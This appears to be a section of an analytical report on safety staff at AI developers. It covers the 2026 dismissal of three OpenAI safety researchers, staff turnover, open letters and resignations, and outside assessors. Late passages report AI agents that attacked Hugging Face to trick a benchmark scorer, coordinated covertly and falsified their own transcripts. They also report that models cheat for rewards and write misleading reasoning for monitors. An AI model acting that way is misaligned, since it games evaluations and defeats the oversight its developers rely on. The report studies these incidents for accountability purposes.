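A research leader told staff on Wednesday 7 October that the company strongly agreed with these recommendations. The researchers published the letter the next day. On 9 October OpenAI said in a public statement, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), that it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" and that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information. The company denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that the three had broken policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It did not give a more specific reason, according to ABC News'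 *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI's claim of a further breach and the researchers' claim that the stated reasons were a pretext are therefore both allegations without public evidence. The letter went to the bodies that oversee safety, but research leaders gave the public reply, and none of those bodies appears to have published its own view.

On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked Altman what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a reason to fire them. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Democrats set a deadline of 13 November and asked Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published an answer, and a letter from members of Congress can't compel one.

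OpenAI kept working with outside assessors after the dismissals. It signed up the four embedded assessors in mid-November, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that all three former employees objected that the access fell short of what Altman had promised.

### Telling discipline from retaliation

The dismissals at first look like retaliation. OpenAI dismissed three prominent safety researchers on the same afternoon, gave them no written reasons, and cited contact with outsiders during a dispute over how much outsiders should see. Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024 had some of the same features.

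But people who work on safety with outside groups such as METR also have more chances to break a rule about outside contact, so even a fair leak investigation might reach outspoken safety researchers first. OpenAI had also tolerated a lot of public criticism from these three, and a leak had just occurred on a subject they knew well.

Balesni's project shows how hard it can be to separate a safety concern from a trade secret. He wanted companies to rule out certain model designs, and it is difficult to explain the danger of a design without describing it. Even from a carefully edited proposal, an expert might infer that some company was considering the design. A researcher and a security officer could therefore disagree in good faith about whether the document was safe to share. Nobody has shown that this happened with Balesni's proposal.

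The disappearing messages don't settle much either. Korbak calls them a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and they protect a conversation if someone steals a phone. But they also prevent an employer from checking what its staff sent. If the deleted messages were innocent, the researchers lost evidence that could have cleared them.

OpenAI's reluctance to explain is just as hard to interpret. A company that had fired someone for a serious breach might stay vague to protect that person's privacy or avoid repeating the secret in public. A company that had invented a pretext would stay vague too. Suppose an observer thinks retaliation and discipline are equally likely, and that a company would be vague in 95% of retaliation cases and 90% of fair ones. Vagueness then raises the probability of retaliation from 50% to only

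0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%.

Most observers' views of the case will therefore depend largely on what they already thought of OpenAI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observed that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, which he attributed to the company's record. He also accepted that OpenAI might have good reasons that it can't easily share.

Much better evidence probably exists inside the company. If OpenAI had only warned other employees for using disappearing messages with suppliers or recruits, that would suggest retaliation, whereas dismissing people in sales for the same thing would suggest ordinary discipline. It would also help to know who proposed dismissing the three, when, and what happened to the other people interviewed about the leak. The three can waive their own privacy, but they don't have their colleagues' personnel files. A court could order OpenAI to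 produce such records if one of them sued.

Both explanations could also be partly true. A manager might find a real but minor breach and punish it more harshly because the employee had been a nuisance for months. OpenAI could then point to a broken rule even if the employee was right about why she lost her job.

### How a justified dismissal can silence others

Even if OpenAI's undisclosed evidence would persuade any fair person that the three dismissals were justified, a colleague of the three still can't see it. She knows that they talked to outside safety groups, criticised the company and no longer work there. If she talks to outside groups too, she can't tell whether she is doing what got them fired.

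A small rise in the researcher's estimated chance of being dismissed can change what she does. In the earlier calculation, she stopped speaking up once that chance passed 0.5%. If the dismissals raise her estimate from 0.1% to 1%, she will say nothing, even though she still thinks there is a 99% chance she won't be dismissed. This could happen even if the company had no intention of punishing her, and the company would never learn what she had decided not to report.

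The effect should be much smaller if staff know what the offence was. If OpenAI had announced that someone sold a design document to a competitor, the researcher would know that she does nothing similar. A vague phrase such as "mishandled sensitive information" could describe much of her normal work. Withholding the details therefore protects the privacy of three people but leaves hundreds of others unsure what the offence was.

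Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues had become afraid to talk to outside groups and to raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand and he has an interest in the dispute, but frightened people rarely give their names, so first-hand accounts would probably be scarce even if he is right. Mowshowitz noticed that current OpenAI staff had said nothing publicly about the case. They may have been afraid, or thought it wrong to discuss colleagues whose files they hadn't seen.

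OpenAI could get a better measure by comparing how many safety concerns staff raised each month, and how often they contacted approved outside groups, before and after 1 October. A fall in both would suggest that staff were keeping concerns to themselves, although new restrictions on outside contact could alone explain a fall in contact with those groups.

Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI can't repair this with reassurances, because it would express support for open debate whether or not it meant it. Staff would learn more if they saw someone criticise the company sharply, work closely with outsiders and then get promoted.

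### Remedies that might have helped

#### Written rules for outside contact

OpenAI says its policies on sensitive information were clear, but the three wrote that policies for the Hugging Face investigation were "being developed in real time". Both could be true if a general ban on sharing secrets was clear but nobody had said how it applied to an outsider METR had hired to read OpenAI's logs.

A useful rule would name the outside groups, the approved messaging systems and the subjects staff may not discuss, along with someone who can decide unclear cases within a day. Anthropic has done part of this by telling staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures, which it thought too likely to leak. Under a full rule of this kind, Korbak could have discussed the breach freely, but only on an approved system that kept the messages. Balesni would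 have needed written permission before sharing a proposal about architectures, and could have shown that permission to the investigators when they called him in.

Written rules on contact with outside groups wouldn't have helped Wang, whose reported offence didn't involve any. Such rules can also be clear but far too strict. An employee who reads OpenAI's limits on talking to Apollo Research's assessors will understand what is allowed, but may decide not to contact them at all.

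#### Independent review before dismissal

A reviewer from outside management could have examined the phones, the documents and OpenAI's treatment of similar cases before the dismissals took effect. Meanwhile, the company could have cut off the researchers' access and kept paying them for three weeks, which would have protected its secrets almost as well as firing them. Without releasing the evidence, the reviewer could then have published a conclusion, for example that the breaches were serious and that OpenAI had dismissed others for similar ones.

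This would have helped most in the 2026 case, because it gets round the confidentiality that prevents outsiders from judging. It would also have put the decision to someone the researchers hadn't argued with. Korbak had disagreed with colleagues over METR's access, and OpenAI hasn't said who decided to dismiss him.

The reviewer would need to be independent. Staff would have little reason to believe her if the chief executive chose her, so it might be better for the Safety and Security Committee to appoint her. A company would also have to decide who qualifies for a review, because almost everyone on a safety team has raised a concern, and a few people might raise one to make themselves harder to fire. Limiting reviews to dismissals within a year of a recorded concern would keep the number manageable. An employee who made a false claim would gain only a few weeks' pay, since the reviewer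 could still approve the dismissal.

#### Reasons in writing

A letter that named the document, the date and the rule would have given each researcher a specific allegation to answer and made it harder for OpenAI to change its explanation later. The company's concern for the researchers' privacy would not have been an obstacle, because each researcher could have chosen whether to publish the letter. OpenAI might still have had to describe confidential information in general terms.

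Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him he was fired for sending a specific document. The two sides still disagree about the motive, but the explanation at least let outsiders ask whether sending the document deserved dismissal. Mowshowitz thinks the explanation made OpenAI look worse, and suspects that the experience may have influenced how it handled the 2026 case. If so, companies will rarely give detailed reasons unless a law or their own policy requires it.

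#### Published outcome statistics

AIWI already asks developers to publish how many people report concerns and how many of them later leave. For dismissals alone, the numbers would be small. Suppose a company dismissed 2% of all its staff, and three of the 40 employees who had raised concerns. If each of the 40 had the same 2% chance of dismissal, three or more would be dismissed about 5% of the time. That looks suspicious, but the calculation assumes that the dismissals were independent, which would be wrong if one investigation covered all three people. It could also mislead because people who raise concerns may have more contact with outsiders.

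The figures would be much more informative if they covered several years and several companies, especially if they included resignations, since a manager can make someone's job so unpleasant that she quits. Outsiders would have learned very little from them about Korbak, Balesni and Wang in October 2026, but the figures could still have helped the three researchers' colleagues. If 200 people had raised concerns in the previous two years and 197 still worked there, an employee with something to report could have judged her own risk better than she could from three dismissals and a rumour about a memo.

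## Staff turnover and public warnings

Figures on what happens to people who raise concerns would exclude staff who leave for other reasons. A researcher may take a better offer, tire of the hours or lose her team in a reorganisation. When she leaves, the company loses what she knew about its earlier mistakes, and whoever sees the next warning sign may never have seen one like it.

### What leaves with a person

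Suppose a security engineer handles a strange alert in June and leaves in September. Her replacement can read her closed ticket to learn what happened and what she decided. The ticket probably doesn't include that she hesitated for an hour, or that she let the test continue only because another team had promised a fix by Friday. When a similar alert arrives in November, he may not even know the ticket exists.

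When a safety employee leaves, she takes her contacts with her. She knew which infrastructure engineer would answer a call at midnight and believe her. Her replacement has the same access and reporting policy, but without her contacts, he will start by filling in a form.

He doesn't inherit her standing either. Leaders had seen her raise four alarms, three of them justified, so they knew roughly how much weight to give a fifth. They have no such record for him, however good he is.

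When a safety employee leaves, the loss of her dissenting view is hard to spot because meetings become more pleasant without it. If she was the one who always asked what would happen if the monitoring failed, launch reviews will finish earlier, and the directors will read in the minutes that everyone agreed.

Before OpenAI dismissed him, Tomek Korbak worked on why the written reasoning of its Astra models had become harder to monitor, according to the letter from Korbak and colleagues. OpenAI presumably has his files, but files rarely record every explanation someone tried and rejected. Anyone at METR with a follow-up question for him about the Hugging Face breach would have to start again with somebody else.

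### Three people who remember

Suppose three people at a company remember an incident well enough to recognise the next one, and each has a 25% chance of leaving in any year. The chance that a given one of them is still there after two years is

0.75² = 0.5625, or about 56%.

If they leave independently, the company forgets the incident only if all three happen to go. The chance that at least one remains is

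1 − (1 − 0.5625)³ ≈ 92%.

But if all three always leave together, for example because the company dissolves their team and they quit, the chance that at least one remains is only 56%, the same as for a single person. The risk of losing all three rises from 8% to 44%.

On average, 1.7 of the three remain after two years in both cases. A company that tracks only annual turnover would therefore see no difference between the two cases.

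Real teams are somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that the company closes the team and everyone on it leaves. If it doesn't, each person has a one in six chance of leaving for her own reasons, which keeps her total risk at 25% a year. The chance that at least one remains after two years is then

0.9² × [1 − (1 − (5/6)²)³] ≈ 79%.

So even a modest risk of closure undoes much of the benefit of having three people who remember. A company can reduce the damage by recording why people made their decisions during an incident and by spreading those who remember it across more than one team. Dissolving a team does much less harm if its members stay at the company, as long as someone thinks to ask them when the next alert comes in.

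### Exit, voice and loyalty

The calculation treats the three as interchangeable, but the people who leave a safety team may differ from those who stay. The economist Albert Hirschman explained why this matters in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Someone who thinks an organisation is getting worse can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, makes her slower to leave and so gives voice more time to work.

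Hirschman was puzzled that Nigeria's railways stayed bad despite competition from lorries. He argued that the customers who cared most about good service, and who would have complained loudest, had switched to lorries. The railways could rely on public money, so their managers barely missed the lost fares, and they no longer heard those customers' complaints.

Something similar can happen to a safety team. Suppose ten researchers each estimate the chance that a planned launch will go badly. Three of them say 30%, 25% and 20%, and the other seven say 5%. The average is 11%, but it falls to 5% if the three most worried people resign. An executive who surveys the team every quarter would see the average estimate drop by more than half, even though nobody has changed their mind and the launch is as dangerous as before.

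The seven who remain may also become quieter. They no longer hear the arguments of the three who left, and any of them who objected would now be the most worried person in the room.

However, staff who raise concerns internally have some leverage because they could leave, though they lose it once they do. Fortune (2024) cited reports of pay packages as high as $10 million for experienced AI researchers and engineers, so a company has good reason to listen to someone a rival would hire. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, whom it had just dismissed. He was back within days. The board was under other pressure too, but it could hardly ignore the prospect of losing almost all its staff.

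Loyalty can help or hurt. Hirschman discussed American officials who disliked the Vietnam War but stayed in their jobs. The worse the policy became, the more they could persuade themselves that the country needed them in government. Some came to be accepted as doubters, and their colleagues could predict and discount their objections.

Staff at AI developers can make a similar argument. A researcher who believes that her employer is more careful than its rivals has a reason to stay however dangerous the work becomes, because it would be more dangerous without her. She may be right, but a chief executive who knows that she will never leave can ignore her without risking her resignation.

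### The record of departures

Most of the best-known departures of safety staff were from OpenAI. The table also includes some senior people with other jobs, and it gives only the reasons that people or companies stated. The information on Daniel Kokotajlo comes from CoinGeek, and the information on OpenAI's changes in 2026 comes mostly from Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*. The entries for the two departures of February 2026 are based on Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) and FutureParty's *AI Leaders Raise AI Alarm Bells*.

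| Date | Developer | What happened | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | OpenAI | Governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left | He had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly |
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Chief scientist Ilya Sutskever left | A new project that mattered to him personally |
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Jan Leike left, who had led the Superalignment team with Sutskever | He criticised OpenAI's approach to safety |
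| May 2024 | OpenAI | The company dissolved the Superalignment team | To integrate its work with the rest of research |
| August 2024 | OpenAI | Co-founder John Schulman moved to Anthropic | To concentrate on alignment; he said OpenAI had supported such work |
| October 2024 | OpenAI | Policy adviser Miles Brundage left, and the company closed its AGI Readiness team | He wanted more independence and freedom to publish |
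| August 2025 | xAI | Co-founder Igor Babuschkin left | To start an investment firm that would also support safety research |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Safety researcher Mrinank Sharma left | He had seen how hard it is to act on one's values; he also wanted to write poetry |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | A researcher left in the same week as Sharma | Ethical concerns |
| Early 2026 | OpenAI | The company disbanded its Mission Alignment team | None given by Tom's Guide |
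| July 2026 | OpenAI | Johannes Heidecke, head of Safety Systems, announced that he was leaving | None given by Tom's Guide |
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI | Head of ethics Chloé Bakalar and chief futurist Josh Achiam left | None given by Tom's Guide |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Researcher Jacob Coxon left | He thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly |

The table is incomplete, and it leaves out the three people dismissed in October because they didn't choose to leave. Google DeepMind and Meta are missing, but that doesn't mean their safety staff stay longer. Journalists cover OpenAI closely, and someone who leaves quietly may never appear in the news.

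#### How fast safety staff leave

In June 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) counted at least ten people who had quit the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology. This count does not give a departure rate, because ten people would be 5% of 200 safety staff but 0.05% of a workforce of 20,000. It also leaves out how many equally worried people stayed or joined.

In August 2024, Kokotajlo gave one of the few estimates of staff turnover that include the original number of staff. He thought that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on the safety of AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks, and that only about 16 remained. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and believed in its scientific approach to risk (Fortune, 2024).

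For comparison, the venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that 67% of OpenAI's hires were still at the company after two years. Its estimates were 80% for Anthropic, 78% for Google DeepMind and 64% for Meta. OpenAI's figure implies that about 18% of people leave each year. At that rate, roughly four of Kokotajlo's 30 colleagues would have left in eight months, whereas he counted 14 departures.

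That is a big gap, but the comparison is rough. Kokotajlo had left in protest and was estimating from outside, and he may have counted people who only changed teams. SignalFire's estimate covers staff of all kinds and a different period. A much fairer comparison would be between OpenAI's safety researchers and its other researchers of similar seniority over the same months. If half of the other researchers had also left, the cause was probably not specific to safety and might have been the job market or the turmoil after Altman's dismissal.

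#### Why people leave

The reasons departing staff give for leaving are only partly reliable. Someone who wants a reference, or who signed an agreement not to criticise the company, may describe a protest as a career move. Someone about to publish a book or start a rival company may do the opposite. Schulman's case is unusually clear because he ruled out the obvious interpretation, that OpenAI had neglected alignment.

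Tom's Guide points out that it would be unfair to attribute OpenAI's departures to a shared disagreement without evidence connecting them. Three senior people might leave within weeks of each other because a reorganisation abolished their jobs or because their shares vested on the same date. Whatever their reasons for leaving, such a cluster still damages early warning because the company loses their institutional memory, as the 56% figure illustrates.

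### The case for reorganisation

A company that closes a safety team may still be working on safety. OpenAI has been moving some responsibility for safety closer to the people who build its models. A separate team that joins at the end of development can find problems, but only after colleagues have made many of the important choices.

For example, if the tester with the Portuguese filter had worked in the development team from the start, she might have noticed months earlier that the filter had hardly any Portuguese training data. Adding some would have taken a few days. Finding the same gap ten days before a launch leads to a dispute that Compliance has to review.

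Spreading people across teams also helps preserve knowledge of past incidents. Three people who remember an incident are less likely to leave together if they work in different teams, so the chance that at least one remains should be closer to 92% than to 56%. But they will also talk to each other less, so if each sees one odd sign, nobody may notice that there are three.

The main objection to placing safety testers in development teams is that a separate team can push back against people whose job is to make models more capable. A tester who works with the developers may find a flaw earlier, but she may argue about it less if her promotion depends on the manager who has to meet the launch date. A company could get most of both benefits by having her sit with the developers while a safety leader outside the team decides her pay and reviews, much as NASA gives its technical authorities their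 own line of command. Comparing how early in development staff found serious flaws, and how often they got a schedule moved, before and after a reorganisation would help show whether it worked.

#### People who change companies

Staff who move to another developer take their knowledge with them, which may be good for safety overall. Leike went to Anthropic to do basically the same job he had done at OpenAI, and Korbak went from Anthropic to OpenAI. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang started a position paper with researchers from across the industry on keeping models' reasoning readable. This kind of collaboration is presumably easier for people with friends in several companies.

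Fortune suggested in 2024 that a company's commitment to safety might become increasingly important in attracting talent. If so, companies that are careless about safety would lose staff as a result, a kind of pressure that Hirschman's railway managers never felt.

The drawback is that the best safety staff might all go to the most careful developer, leaving the least careful one with fewer people to notice what its models are doing. Whether that makes the world safer depends on which developer builds the most dangerous model.

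### From inside voice to public warning

Unlike a railway passenger who switches to lorries, a researcher who leaves an AI developer can't forget about it if she thinks its models could endanger everyone. Hirschman expected people in that position to keep fighting from outside. Other people go public without leaving.

Staff who warn the public usually think that speaking up internally hasn't been enough. Their leaders may disagree with them about the danger, or may agree but feel unable to act alone because a competitor would overtake them. A public warning has to achieve something different in each case. The first of the big staff letters was about companies that might not listen.

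#### The Right to Warn letter, June 2024

A 2024 open letter by OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff called for a "right to warn" about AI. Of its 13 signatories, 11 were from OpenAI and two were from Google DeepMind, one of whom had previously worked at Anthropic (Robins-Early, *OpenAI and Google DeepMind workers warn of AI industry risks*). Six signed anonymously, according to The Hill. Kokotajlo and four other signatories had recently quit OpenAI over safety.

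They argued that, without effective government oversight, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold these companies to account. But broad confidentiality agreements allowed them to raise their concerns only with the companies that might be at fault. They asked developers to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risks.
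2. It will create a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board and regulators.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share information about risks after other routes have failed.

OpenAI responded that it already held regular question-and-answer sessions with the board and office hours with its leaders, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. These might help with the third principle, but a researcher who visits an executive during office hours is not anonymous.

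By late 2026, OpenAI had partly met the letter's first two principles, with milder exit agreements and an anonymous line, but its ban on media leaks still conflicted with the fourth. The letter's influence on these changes is hard to judge because the company was also under pressure from press coverage and California law.

#### Pacing the Frontier, July 2026

Two years later, a staff letter attracted about a hundred times as many signatories, including many of their bosses. It had 1,134 signatories on 28 July, the day it appeared (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The count passed 1,200 the next day and later reached 1,386, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes* (2026). Almost half of the first signatories worked at Anthropic.

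Pacing the Frontier (2026) says that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Each company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

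The signatories asked for a way to slow AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow it yet. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they didn't want a pause. Some wanted more than the text asked for. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the AI race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that survival depended on coordinating to slow it down. The Decoder noted that the signatories didn't agree with one another.

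Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei signed the letter, as did OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic endorsed the letter. OpenAI's statement was more cautious, placing the need for pacing "at some point in the future" (quoted in The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*). Representative Josh Gottheimer backed the letter a week after it appeared (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *STATEMENT* (2026)).

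Such strong support from their leaders made it even safer for staff to sign. Only about a quarter of the first signatories withheld their names, compared with nearly half for Right to Warn. The letter is therefore good evidence that concern about speed is widespread, but weak evidence that staff would oppose their own leaders over it. The leaders also risked little by supporting the letter, because the signatories addressed their demand to the US government.

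The letter may still have been useful. John Schulman, by then chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because it would help establish common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A researcher who thinks the industry is moving too fast may stay silent because she assumes her colleagues disagree. She can't easily keep assuming that after seeing hundreds of their names on the letter. Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

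#### Jacob Coxon's resignation, September 2026

Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He was probably not safety staff in the usual sense. On 8 September he announced on X that he was leaving because the two companies were racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives".

He thought that OpenAI's staff had not deeply absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but wanted to get there first because they believed no rival would act as responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his appeal to other researchers to consider whether to keep their heads down or "call for different conditions". He did not ask for a specific safeguard or disclose a specific incident.

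Two senior colleagues at Anthropic backed him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Both were still working at Anthropic when they spoke out. A junior researcher might not feel as free to do that.

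Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). According to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times, OpenAI's leader, Altman, told staff that week that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. The report also states that Anthropic's leader, Amodei, published an essay on 12 September arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly, and that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed.

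The leaders had been moving in that direction before Coxon resigned. In June, Anthropic had called for a coordinated way to pause. Altman had talked about the need for pacing in July, and Pachocki had argued for slowing down just before the resignation. Coxon may have affected the timing or the tone, but he clearly changed who could hear the argument. One Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues that "Jacob took the group chat public."

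Such a warning has limited value as evidence. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) took the researchers seriously because they see unreleased models, but conceded that outsiders could not validate such vague statements. It is also unclear how much of their concern comes from inside information. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad from losing control of AI at 10%. Hubinger's figure is close to that, though it covers a much shorter period.

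A researcher who publicly reported that a particular model deletes its logs would make a claim far easier to check than a general warning, but she would probably also reveal a company secret. This risk pushes staff who go public towards general statements about danger, which are safer to make and easier to dismiss.

#### The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff

Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff two days after Coxon's post. The coalition had started as an informal side project. It aims to create stronger safeguards and help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin suggested that staff wondering whether to leave should also ask how they could use their leverage if they stayed.

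That is very close to Hirschman's advice. One resignation from a team of 20 is an inconvenience, and the company loses a critic. If 15 of the 20 promise to resign together unless the company finishes a safety test, the company has a strong reason to finish it, and all 15 may still be there next year. Nobody has to go first, because each person can make her promise conditional on the others' promises. The risk is that the company refuses and all 15 resign, which would be the worst case in the turnover example.

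It is unclear how many people have joined the coalition or what safeguards it would demand first. The Irish Times reports no response to it from any company. Citing six people, the newspaper reports that some AI workers were urging top executives to pause development until there were proper safeguards. Two other people said that companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed among themselves to pause. Staff can press a company to keep its own promises, but they can't remove the antitrust obstacle.

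#### The fears Axios reported in November 2026

On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release the most powerful internal models. She drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies.

The sources gave two technical reasons. Models trained with rewards get better at cheating to earn them as they become more capable, sometimes by getting around safeguards. The most advanced models also show less of their reasoning, or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. One researcher expected that models smarter than their makers would be able to trick them, which would defeat many current safety methods.

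Staff disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. A third option was to keep the strongest models for internal use. Several employees at leading AI companies felt that executives no longer understood how severe the risks were. That seems to conflict with Marks's remark that senior people worry more, although a very worried executive can still launch a model out of greater fear of a rival.

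Two dozen sources is a lot for a news story, but that number can't show what share of the staff agree. "Many employees" could mean 50 or 2,000. Journalists also hear more from people who are alarmed than from people who are not. An anonymous survey of everyone who works with the unreleased models would measure agreement much better, and either company could run one in a week.

OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. According to Infobae, it had described some of these on 18 November, before the article appeared, including one for stronger evidence during training that a model behaves as intended. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Neither company had announced that it would stop releasing its strongest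 models.

Some lawmakers wanted more than statements from spokespeople. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* quotes Representative Greg Casar as saying that Americans deserved to hear from the employees directly. A hearing could bring out details missing from a short post on X, but people who had spoken anonymously would have to give their names.

Anthropic also objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". This is hard to dispute, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had been running in an internal test. Keeping models internal would also make early warning depend more on staff. Customers and independent researchers can't find faults in a model they have never used, so if companies stop releasing their strongest models, most of the people able to notice a warning sign would be employees, many of whom are already wondering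 whether to leave.

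## Inside roles compared with outside assessors, auditors and regulators

An assessor who works for another organisation can give a developer's directors bad news without losing her job. She may also continue working on a problem after many of the developer's safety staff have left. But the developer usually decides whether to give her access. How much she can add to early warning depends on what prompts the assessment, what she can see, whom she may talk to, what she may publish, who pays her, and whether she can require the company to act.

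### Testing before a release

For years the usual outside check was a test of a nearly finished model shortly before its release. The assessor sends the model tasks remotely through an API. OpenAI published its terms for this work in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Testers can't compel the company to do anything, and they need written approval before they publish. They sign a confidentiality agreement, and anything they learn from an unreleased model counts as confidential. OpenAI offers to pay all of them, though some decline, and payment never depends on the results.

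Outside experts can still have some influence. When OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, it asked outside experts to review its method for estimating the worst that someone could do with the model. OpenAI changed the method in response and gave reasons for rejecting the recommendations it didn't adopt. The tester with the Portuguese filter can't count on OpenAI's review of safety concerns to lead to a change or to give reasons for rejecting one.

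The main weakness of release testing is that it starts late and looks only at the model. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement. OpenAI let METR read the model's raw reasoning and use a version without the normal guardrails, but OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the write-up. When METR published it on 26 June, OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other notes inside the company for six weeks, which METR had little chance of discovering through an API. GPT-5.6 Sol later turned out to be one of the two models behind the July attack.

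Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the breach, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo stood to benefit from this argument because it was preparing to become an embedded assessor, but the dates support the argument.

METR has also tried assessing companies on a schedule that doesn't depend on their launches. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, as well as a public version. This assessment covers more developers than any other outside assessment described here, but the companies approved which non-public facts could appear in the public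 version, so a company could keep an embarrassing one out.

### The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

After the breach, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to study how its agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI at first allowed two days, then invited the investigators back twice, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). It gave the three investigators about 1,300 agent transcripts with raw reasoning and arranged for them to talk with staff. A blog post by the company noze, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, describes the work as unpaid.

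Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the investigators found about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on the message board, and about 700 of them had gradually joined the attack. The agents also organised work to conceal what they were doing, including altering the records of their own actions. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts examined were falsified, so anyone reading the logs had to consider that an agent might have rewritten them.

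The inquiry also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting their answers. Many press accounts described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the test, but the agents could already produce an answer to any task. According to Greenblatt (2026), they had developed a cheat that worked on the whole test within four hours. A company that believed the press accounts might have tried to prevent another attack only by hiding its answers better.

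The three investigators had far more material than they could read in six days. If they had all read transcripts for eight hours a day, they would have had less than seven minutes per transcript. They relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis and acknowledged that these have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers." Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

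OpenAI also chose the period they would study. Greenblatt's summary gives it as 7 to 13 July, while the version Wijk and colleagues published on Redwood's website lists dates from 26 June. Neither period includes late May, when an internal team first noticed agents reaching the internet. The inquiry therefore reveals much more about what the agents did than about why the company didn't act on the signs its staff had seen.

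OpenAI could also redact the report. The investigators wrote that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their statement is reassuring about the redactions, but it doesn't cover the choice of dates.

According to The Decoder, METR wants future inquiries to go further and establish whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower inquiry could publish the basic facts sooner. Even a fast inquiry starts after the harm has occurred, so it can give early warning only of later incidents.

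### What OpenAI promised its assessors and what it signed

Embedded assessment is meant to place outsiders inside a company before anything goes wrong. Anthropic committed to it first, and on 12 September 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match the commitment and give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had published four areas and seven principles for this work, including time to fix problems before assessors publish them. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements that gave each of its four partners a different task.

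| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
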